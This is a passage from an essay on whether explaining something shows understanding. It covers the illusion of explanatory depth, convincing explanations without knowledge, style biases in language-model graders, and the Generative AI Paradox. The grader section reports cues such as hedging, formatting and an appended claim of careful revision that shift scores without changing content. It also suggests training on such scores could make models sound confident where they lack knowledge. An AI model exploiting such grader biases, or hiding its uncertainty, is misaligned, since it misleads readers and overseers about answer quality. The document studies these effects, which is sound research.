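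Making up a *correct* explanation is hard for both people and models, but only if the question is new, like the one about the planet with the ten-degree tilt, and the examiner checks the answer. An examiner who marks a familiar explanation by how convincing it sounds has lost most of the protection that human limits used to provide against mistaking fluency for understanding.

### Good talkers and coached pupils

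Even among people, the quality of an explanation depends partly on how well the person speaks. An articulate student can get more credit than she deserves, and a student who understands the subject but speaks hesitantly can get less. Both errors push the likelihood ratio towards 1, the first by raising the false-positive rate and the second by lowering the true-positive rate.

Verbal ability probably doesn't account for all of the findings above. Modrek and Lombrozo's scores predicted mathematics slightly better than English, but they should have predicted English better if they mainly measured skill with words. In Legare and Lombrozo's second study, all the children said something about the machine, and those who explained it were no better than the rest at remembering colours and decorations. The children who explained are therefore less likely to have simply been more talkative or attentive.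 Neither comparison is decisive, since mathematics tests contain many words and a child may need some verbal skill to explain anything.

Some coaching improves students' understanding along with their explanations. Teachers can train students to explain things to themselves as they study, and Modrek and Lombrozo cite research in which this improved the science results of students who began with little knowledge. But a tutor who hands out model answers improves only the explanations, and physics students can learn to state laws that they can't apply. An examiner who sees only the finished explanation can't tell which kind of coaching a student has had.

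### What institutions did in 2026

AI made model answers available to everyone, on any topic, at almost no cost. If a student who understands nothing can hand in as good an essay as one who understands the subject, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a good essay is no evidence of understanding. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medalist at Berkeley, stopped marking homework for correctness and now gives credit for handing it in. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Borcherds sees "no easy way to tell the difference between human and AI generated work" and admits that the new system isn't very good either.

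Other teachers have gone back to oral assessment, a trend among business schools that Times Higher Education describes in *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). In November the Guardian summed up the advice of the Office for Students, England's university regulator, as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026) objects in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect the integrity of assessments without scrapping coursework.

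Oral examinations make it harder to judge understanding separately from verbal ability. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may reward "the gift of the gab" without teaching it. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that examiners who mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer.

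Researchers face the same difficulty with one another's papers. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. These people probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions about them. STOC therefore requires a video with every paper for its 2027 meeting. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the 2027 list has 1,665.

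STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves, and the video isn't judged on polish. Reviewers mainly judge the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper solely because the talk is poor. This policy puts a lot of weight on one explanation and could hurt a nervous speaker whose proof is sound.

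The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing the rules in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), thinks the video will show that at least one author understands the paper. He worries about authors who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. He also expects viewers to easily spot a script written by AI, which seems optimistic if the author has rehearsed well. The bigger weakness is that viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions, and the conference was worried about authors who can't answer them.

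*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty urged hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. One of the group's suggestions is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and the audience can ask about any step. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could do some of the checking, though he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

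Mathematicians reached similar conclusions at a Harvard meeting in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that job applications might include explanatory videos. It also recommends that if a paper doesn't say who did what, its authors should together understand it "at a granular level". It adds that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a computer has checked the proof.

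All of these measures still test people by having them explain, but they change the conditions. At the blackboard, a candidate has no chatbot and few notes and must rely on memory, and people remember meaning much better than wording. An examiner can also cut a language model off from the web, but the model still has whatever it stored in training.

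## The illusion of explanatory depth

Examiners ask candidates to explain a subject because asking them whether they understand it is unreliable. People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Most believe they know how a zip or a flush toilet works, for example, and many discover that they don't when they try to explain it in detail. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), where "folk science" means the informal ideas about how the world works that everyone has, including scientists.

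### The rating experiment

Rozenblit and Keil reported twelve studies, many of them variations on one procedure. The first had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, and the second had 33 undergraduates. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describe the main steps:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 by looking at examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of a crossbow.
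2. They rated how well they understood each of 48 items, such as a zip, a speedometer, a helicopter and a quartz watch.
3. They wrote an explanation of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next, and then rated themselves again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, which they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's short account of each item and rated themselves once more.

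In these later ratings, participants judged how much they had known at the start, so a lower number meant that they now thought their first rating was too high. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that people explaining locks, toilets or bicycles may name only one or two correct components.

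Rozenblit and Keil repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, self-ratings fell much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots. They did not fall for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. People who were overconfident about everything would have overrated themselves on facts and procedures too, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion mainly affects knowledge of how things work. Mills and Keil (2004) tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. They found a clear illusion for devices only in the two older groups, and no illusion for procedures.

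### Why people overrate themselves

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes of the illusion. First, people can often work out how a can opener works while looking at it, and may mistake this for knowing it from memory. Second, they may confuse levels of detail. Someone who knows that the brakes stop a car can feel that they know how the brake lines and pads do it. Third, explanations have no obvious end. People can tell whether they remember the capital of Peru, but few know in advance what a full explanation of a toilet would contain. Fourth, people seldom explain devices to anyone, so they have little record of their failures.

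Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected a simpler cause, that people misread the first question. Someone who rates their understanding of zips as 5 may mean that they know what a zip does and how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested 83 students and told some of them from the outset to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. Among those students, the illusion disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for a zip. So at least part of the original effect came from people answering a different question from the one the experimenters meant.

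Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possible cause. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate a second time, whatever happens in between. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it doesn't by itself explain why the average falls.

The basic finding has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they collect the data.) It is less certain how much of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding comes from explaining.

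### Drawing a bicycle

A fall in ratings shows that people became less confident in their understanding, but it doesn't show what they knew. Keil cites a study by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson (2006), who tested people's knowledge of bicycles. She gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have had to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing doesn't explain the mistakes, because 40% also made mistakes when they only had to pick the right picture out of four.

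Among 68 keen cyclists, 9% made a mistake in the drawing, as did 16% of non-experts who had a real bicycle in front of them. The second figure fits Rozenblit and Keil's idea that people rely on what they can see and mistake it for knowledge.

Lawson's participants also rated their knowledge of bicycles before and after the task. Their ratings only weakly predicted how well they did. In the first group, the initial ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in errors. A teacher who asks a class "Do you all understand?" gets evidence that is about as weak.

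Surprisingly, the ratings hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in a second group, where 60% drew something wrong. Neither fall was statistically significant. Some people did remark that they knew less than they had thought, and those who drew the bicycle correctly had no reason to lower their rating. But a drawing may also be easier to finish than an explanation. Someone who doesn't know where the chain goes can still draw it somewhere without leaving a gap in the picture. If that is right, trying to explain exposes the illusion mainly when people get stuck, and those who can finish a wrong answer may learn very little from giving it.

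### Explaining something else

Most researchers assumed that explaining how a zip works lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it reveals gaps in what they know about zips. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested this in three preregistered online experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023). Participants rated six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, another group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

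| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they didn't explain | Copied a text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices (240 people) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no such group |
| Six devices (327 people) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| Devices, nature and politics (264 people) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People who had tried to explain a helicopter also lowered their ratings of how well they understood zips. In the third experiment, the effect crossed subject areas, and explaining how snow forms lowered ratings for speedometers. Even copying a text lowered ratings slightly. In the second experiment, the copiers' ratings fell about half as much as ratings for the explained device, so simply rating the same thing twice seems to account for a good part of the effect. However, earlier studies with comparison groups had usually found no fall without an explanation,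 and Meyers and colleagues had changed the procedure, for example by leaving out the training with the crossbow.

In the second and third experiments, participants read instructions before the first rating to consider whether they could give a step-by-step causal explanation. Ratings still fell further among explainers than among copiers, so misreading the question can't fully explain the drop.

Wilson objects that participants made all their second ratings on one page, which invited them to compare the items. In Wilson's experiment, people rated twelve devices and explained six of them, and their ratings fell even more for the devices they hadn't explained. Some of the effect remained a week later. Wilson also cites research in which people only reflected on how they would explain something. Their ratings fell, but less than those of people who wrote the explanation out.

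Failing to explain one thing therefore seems to make people more modest about what they know in general, so the fall in ratings is a poor measure of any particular gap in knowledge. A person whose rating for zips drops from 5 to 4 may have found a gap in their knowledge of zips, or may just have become more modest after struggling to explain a helicopter. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher and their understanding of everything else lower.

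### Political policies

The illusion's best-known application is to politics. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) had people rate how well they understood policies such as a national flat tax, explain in detail how a policy would work, and rate themselves again. According to their summary, quoted in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, explaining a policy lowered people's estimates of how well they understood it and made their attitudes more moderate. Neither happened when people listed reasons for their position instead.

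Only the claim about understanding has held up in close replications. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with about a thousand people in all. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. So explaining a flat tax may teach people that they don't know how it would work, but not change how strongly they support it.

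### What the illusion is an error about

The illusion of explanatory depth is the difference between how well someone understands a thing and how well they *think* they understand it. It can be large or small at any level of understanding. An engineer who knows a great deal about helicopters may still overestimate how well she understands them, while someone who knows nothing about them and admits it has no illusion.

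If anything, these experiments support premise 2 of the argument, which says that people who explain a subject well usually understand it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants felt that they understood the devices, but could not explain them well when they tried. This shows that a shallow understanding of a device usually produces a visibly shallow explanation. The experiments do discredit the feeling of understanding as evidence of understanding, along with any test that relies on people to report that feeling.

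Keil doesn't think people are foolish to have such shallow knowledge. Nobody could learn how everything works, and he points out that scientists too have gaps in their theories and depend on colleagues whose methods they only partly follow. Ylikoski reports that Keil has also suggested the feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when to stop looking for more information, though the feeling tends to come too early.

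### What happens when a model explains

In people, the illusion breaks down when they reach a step they can't explain. For example, someone writes that pressing a toilet's handle lifts a valve and lets water out of the tank, but can't say what stops the tank from overflowing when it refills. Both the writer and anyone who reads the unfinished explanation notice the gap.

A language model rarely gets stuck like this, because it can always pick another likely token and continue. It does so as smoothly for an obscure industrial valve, which its training text may hardly cover, as for toilets, which the text covers well. Where a person would leave a gap, a model will often produce a plausible sentence. Its explanation then resembles the drawings in Lawson's study that show the chain connected to the wrong wheel. Trying to explain something reveals the gaps in a person's understanding, but a model's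 attempt may therefore reveal nothing, either to its reader or in what it writes afterwards.

Models sometimes write that they don't know something, and developers train them to do so. When a model is unsure, its probabilities may also be spread over more alternatives, even if its prose shows no uncertainty. In reasoning mode, where a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, it may write down a wrong step, contradict it and try another, which is fairly close to what a person does when an explanation breaks down. But none of this happens reliably enough for a reader to treat a complete explanation as a sign that the model had no gap in its understanding.

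*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer is produced by just another run of the model. The same is true when a model explains a valve, and it can write that explanation without separately checking what it has learned about valves.

### Which comparisons with people are sound

Anyone with access to a model could run Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on it, but no well-known experiment seems to have done so. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) came close in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked models to estimate, before answering a question, whether they could answer it, and also to judge whether an answer they had proposed was true. Both estimates partly predicted whether the model was right. However, the models are now old, and most of the questions called for short answers, so they resemble Rozenblit and Keil's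 questions about capital cities more than their questions about how helicopters work.

Comparing a model's stated confidence before and after it explains something is a sound idea, as long as the experimenter doesn't read too much into a drop. Models learn from text in which people often say that they understood less than they thought, including many descriptions of this experiment. A model could lower its rating after explaining a zip because people do so in such texts. It could also keep the rating steady because the first one is still in the conversation. The work of Meyers and colleagues suggests controls, such as having the model copy out a text or explain something unrelated between the ratings.

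The average fall is a less useful measure than whether the ratings follow the quality of the explanations. Suppose a model rates its understanding of both zips and speedometers at 6, then explains zips correctly and speedometers wrongly. If both ratings drop to 5, the model has lowered its ratings without distinguishing the correct explanation from the wrong one. If zips stay at 6 and speedometers drop to 4, the average falls by the same amount, but writing the explanations has given the model information about which one was wrong. Someone would have to mark the explanations to tell these results apart. Showing the model an expert explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil did with their participants, would also help, because a model that lowers its rating only after reading the correct explanation did not detect the error by writing its own.

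Some of the proposed causes of the illusion can also be tested on models. One is that people confuse what they can see with what they know, and Lawson's participants did much better with a bicycle in the room. An experimenter could give a model the manual for a device, ask how well it could explain the device without the manual, then take the manual away and have it explain. Another proposed cause is that people rarely explain things, but this can't be why a model is overconfident, since explaining is a large part of what models do.

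Other comparisons are only verbal. A confident tone is not a self-rating. A model that confidently gives a wrong explanation of a valve has made a mistake about valves, but nobody has yet measured how it would rate its own knowledge of them. The illusion also doesn't describe a model that explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it, because people under the illusion fail at the explanation itself. Readers may also confuse the model with its users, since *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* use the term for people who read a model's explanation and then overestimate their own understanding.

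The diagnostic question is the easiest part of the procedure to apply to models. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked their students how pulling the handle of an air pump causes air to enter the chamber. A student who had skipped that step in the explanation had to supply it, and the experimenters could see whether the answer was right. Such a question can reveal a gap even if the examinee doesn't notice or admit it. But the examiner has to know how the pump works and choose a question whose answer the model is unlikely to have stored along with the explanation.

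## Convincing explanations without knowledge, and how readers judge them

Most people who ask a model for an explanation don't know the subject well enough to ask a good diagnostic question, so they have to judge the text mainly by how it reads. This matters for premise 1, that models produce good explanations, because readers who judge by the prose can't confirm that the content is right.

### Explaining things that don't exist

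In *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2021) gave students a list of ten concepts. Six were real, such as general relativity. The researchers had invented the other four ("subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance"), so no explanation of those could be correct. They asked some of the students to write the most convincing explanation they could of each concept. Dolan (2021) reports in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* that these students were told to make something up if they didn't know a concept, and not to worry about whether it was true. Other people rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations were.

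Nobody knows anything about subjunctive scaling, so knowledge of it can't explain why some writers were rated higher than others. In both studies, with 483 and 534 students, the more convincing writers tended to score higher on tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning, although the link was modest. Raters in the second study also guessed how intelligent each writer was, and they strongly tended to judge the more convincing writers as more intelligent. Turpin and colleagues think this second link is probably exaggerated, because the raters had only the explanations to judge from.

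The "honest signal" in the title is a term from biology. A poisonous frog's bright colours are an honest signal because the frog really is dangerous. As Turpin and colleagues use the term, a convincing liar can send an honest signal of intelligence while saying nothing true. A convincing explanation of subjunctive scaling is therefore some evidence that its writer has a good vocabulary, but no evidence that the writer knows what subjunctive scaling is. With a real subject, readers can easily confuse verbal skill with knowledge. A polished account of interest rates suggests that its writer is clever, and clever people know more on average, but this is only indirect evidence that the writer knows about interest rates.

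These writers were told to make things up, so the result may not undermine premise 2, that people who explain well usually understand. Before writing, the students had rated how well they knew each concept, and the researchers measured willingness to bullshit by how much students claimed to know the invented ones. Willingness was unrelated to skill, and students with higher test scores were less willing. This suggests that the people who could fake an explanation best may be the least inclined to try. The economics blog post *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021) raises a simpler possibility, that less able students are just more likely to tick "know it well" on a survey.

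Good writing distinguishes some of these students from others because they vary in how well they write. But a current model writes well about nearly everything, so its polished paragraph on interest rates only confirms a general skill with language that the reader already knew it had.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and circular explanations

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether readers notice when an explanation explains nothing. One example was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some readers saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added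 nothing to the reasoning.

Readers preferred the good explanations overall, but adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of the bad ones among 81 novices and 22 students taking a neuroscience class. It didn't raise those ratings among 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when neuroscience was added. Bennett and McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that irrelevant neuroscience has a mild but reliable effect on laypeople.

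*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant sentence again made explanations more convincing mainly to readers with less expertise. The quality of the explanation mattered surprisingly little. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the circular ones 0.20, so the average reader was mildly satisfied with an explanation that had no content. Even some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations two or three points.

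The neuroscience effect doesn't always appear. Väth and colleagues also describe a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation of the curse of knowledge scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. But the exercise used a single example, and the results varied a great deal from year to year.

Since the extra neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, readers might have liked the length. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports follow-up work that found the effect didn't depend on length or jargon. Väth and colleagues mention another possibility, that readers like explanations that refer to a more basic science. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found the same preference in several other sciences. Length also seems to appeal to people by itself. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*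 cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations that listed more causes, and explanations that added an empty label for what was being explained.

Children can often detect circular explanations. In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017) had 53 children aged six to ten judge answers to questions about unfamiliar animals. The eight- and ten-year-olds rated circular answers lower, but the six-year-olds did so less clearly. When the children could compare a circular answer with a non-circular one, all three age groups preferred the non-circular one. The youngest children found it easier to compare two answers than to judge one alone. This is a practical problem for people reading a model's explanation, because they usually have only one to read.

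People can judge an explanation more by who gives it than by what it says. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 143 children aged four to six. An experimenter read them two answers to each science question, one supposedly from a voice assistant such as Alexa and one from another child. For half of the children, the assistant's answers were the circular ones (for example, that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land). On the first question, most children sided with the assistant, about equally often whether its answer was circular or not.

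### Longer answers and more confident readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, most directly tested whether ordinary readers can tell a model's good explanations from its bad ones. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and its reasons, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects and from a trivia quiz. The researchers chose them to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Whether a model's stated reasons also describe how it reached its answer is a separate question, which Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) discuss in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*.

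In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, readers rated the correct one as more likely to be right only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were shaky that readers mostly didn't get from the fluent explanations.

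In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations in three lengths and three levels of stated confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third length was about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

Readers trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. But the explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 57% of the time with no explanation and 54% with long ones, and the data favour no real difference between the two. A long explanation was about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, yet readers treated it as evidence that the answer was right.

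Stated confidence also had a large effect, and this effect can be useful. In the experiment, the wording was unrelated to how confident the model was. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two happened to match, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. So readers respond sensibly to "I'm not sure" if the model writes it when it has reason to be unsure.

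These participants weren't specialists and had little chance of checking the content. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models are also old, and current ones answer far more of these questions correctly, so trusting their explanations would be a mistake less often. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the same readers would be better at noticing when an explanation was wrong.

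People can also misjudge what an explanation has taught them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed non-technical users a spreadsheet-like display of how much each factor had raised or lowered an AI system's individual predictions. The study included 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online. Users generalized from these single cases and felt that they understood how the whole system behaved. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it, as people do after trying to explain how a zip works. Users' reports that they understand therefore don't prove that an explanation is good.

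### When models do the marking

Reading explanations takes time, so researchers and developers increasingly use language models to grade them. This could prevent polished writing from swaying the grade if the models judge content rather than style. Researchers have tested whether they do by changing a text's style, keeping its content as constant as they can, and checking whether the grade changes.

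*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of confident wording. It used 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more cautious one, with instructions to leave the claims and evidence alone. For example, "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version might be "appears challenging" in the cautious one. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

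| Model reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |

In the remaining cases, the two versions tied. The average shifts were small, from 0.1 to 0.8 of a point, but enough to affect decisions on borderline papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted about 106 of the papers only in their confident version and about 14 only in their cautious one. Chance variation between reviews should change decisions about equally often in each direction, so most of that difference comes from the wording.

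The models mainly penalised heavy hedging rather than rewarding confident wording. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges ("appears", "may") per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions above the originals. Adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its scores, but adding emphatic words to a cautious paper didn't reliably raise them. Penalising heavy hedging could be defensible, because authors who hedge every claim may be signalling doubts about their evidence. But here the evidence was the same in both versions, and a model can leave hedges out of an explanation whether or not it has grounds for confidence.

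Other cues move scores by different amounts. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after changes that left the content alone. The paper gives the most detail for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whose average score was 5.84. Adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases raised this by about 0.16, and a more scholarly tone raised it by about 0.17. Inserting plausible academic citations made almost no difference on average. The largest gain, about 0.78, came from appending a statement that the answer had "been carefully revised and professionally refined". But a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score by nearly half a point.

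GPT-4.1 changed its scores least of the seven models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that stronger judges are less biased towards long answers, though the bias doesn't disappear.

Formatting may matter more than length. Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) had five models choose between answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Each model's score was its share of choices for the formatted version minus its share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Four of the five scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four higher-scoring models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

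The models disagreed about length. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their original length without adding content. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the padded answers (scores of 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. But when Soumik cut the shorter answer off partway, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. So content does affect their choices, and style has the most influence when the answers differ little in content.

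These biases can also affect the explanations models write, because developers use model graders' scores in training. If a grader marks down hedges, training on its scores will tend to remove them, even from explanations of things the model doesn't know, which would raise the false-positive rate.

### Do experts and rubrics do better?

An obvious response is to have explanations marked by someone who knows the subject and has a list of what a correct answer must contain. There is evidence that this helps, but it is not clear-cut.

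Hopkins and colleagues (2019) found that experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66. This 2.2-point gap is about three times the gap in Väth and colleagues' mixed sample, but Väth and colleagues found no clear sign in their data that the gap widens with expertise. They suggest that experts may overestimate how well they know their field and so miss what an explanation leaves out. The studies provide stronger evidence that experts resist decorative neuroscience than that they can spot an empty explanation.

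Soumik tried a prompt for model graders that combined several remedies. The grader scored each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and wrote out its analysis before giving a verdict. It then repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order. The combined prompt raised agreement with human judges by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. Llama gained 4.5 points, and the gains for the other two models were too small to be sure of. Written analysis alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so the rubric doesn't account for the whole improvement. The rubric was also general, and a list of the specific points that an explanation of the seasons must include might work better or worse.

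Agreement with people is an imperfect target for model judges because people like long answers too. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that this link effectively disappeared after controlling for human scores. Either the longer answers were better, or people and models both favored length, in which case a judge could match human preferences perfectly and still be rewarding style.

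Premise 1 is therefore best supported where someone has checked whether the content is correct, as Mancoridis and colleagues did with their models' definitions. User ratings and model graders' scores support it less strongly. Its support is weakest in cases like the doctor's, where nobody at hand knows the answer and can check the explanation against it.

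## Producing a correct answer and recognising one

According to Premise 3, explaining is linked to understanding in models as it is in people. One way to test this is to check whether two abilities that go together in people, producing good answers and recognising them, also go together in models. In 2023, researchers reported that they did not in GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time.

### The Generative AI Paradox

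West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-like text without having to understand it, because training rewards them directly for reproducing such text. (One of the authors is Nouha Dziri, who called understanding a prerequisite for correct text in humans.) Their hypothesis concerns a person and a model who are equally good at producing answers in some task. The person should then be better at understanding those answers, by more than a set margin:

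g(person, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here t is the task, g is the generation score, u is the understanding score, and ε is the margin, which should be reasonably large.

Under the formula, the hypothesis can hold even when a model is better at recognising answers than at producing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, and that the person picks the accurate summary from a list 99% of the time and the model 90%. The model recognises summaries better than it writes them, yet the hypothesis holds for any margin below nine points, the difference between the two recognition scores. A study that only compares a model's own two scores therefore can't confirm or refute the hypothesis.

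West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first wrote answers for 13 datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising news and answering commonsense questions. Paid workers judged whether these answers, and others written by people, were acceptable. The models and the workers then chose the correct answer from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on 7 datasets. The people who wrote answers did not take the multiple-choice test, so the study compared groups and did not measure how closely the two abilities go together in any one person.

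When choosing the correct summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time with easy wrong options and 19% of the time with hard ones, while people were consistently accurate. An easy wrong option was the summary of a different article. To make a hard one, the researchers swapped one or two names or similar details in the article for others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version.

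A score of 19% is surprisingly low, because guessing among five or fewer options would have scored at least 20%. Something probably biased GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries, possibly their style, since GPT-4 had written them and people had written the correct ones. The workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, citing their length and elegance. If GPT-4 favours the same style, the 19% partly measures that bias, but the result is still a failure because the summaries it chose were false.

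In the interrogative test, which resembles an oral examination, a model wrote a text and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. For example, it wrote an article to fit a given summary, then had to pick the best summary of that article. The models made frequent mistakes, and people who read the same texts made fewer. But the hypothesis is about how well people answer questions on *their own* writing, which West and colleagues assumed would be nearly perfect and did not measure. The assumption is plausible for simple questions, but without that measurement the test mainly shows that these models read less carefully than people.

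Some of the questions were also debatable. In a small additional study, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house after years of saving money and sketching designs. When asked how many times Bob, one of the friends, sketched the house, it answered that the story mentions one sketch. The researchers marked this wrong because the friends had already spent years sketching designs, but a human author might well have given the same answer.

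West and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, but Midjourney drew the pictures and other programs tried to recognise them, so the result can't show that a single system creates what it doesn't understand. *GENIUS* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for newer image models, which often answered questions about a request correctly but failed to draw the requested image.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The study still matters because it compared models with people, as premise 3 does, while most later work has compared models only with themselves.

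### Three ways to measure the gap

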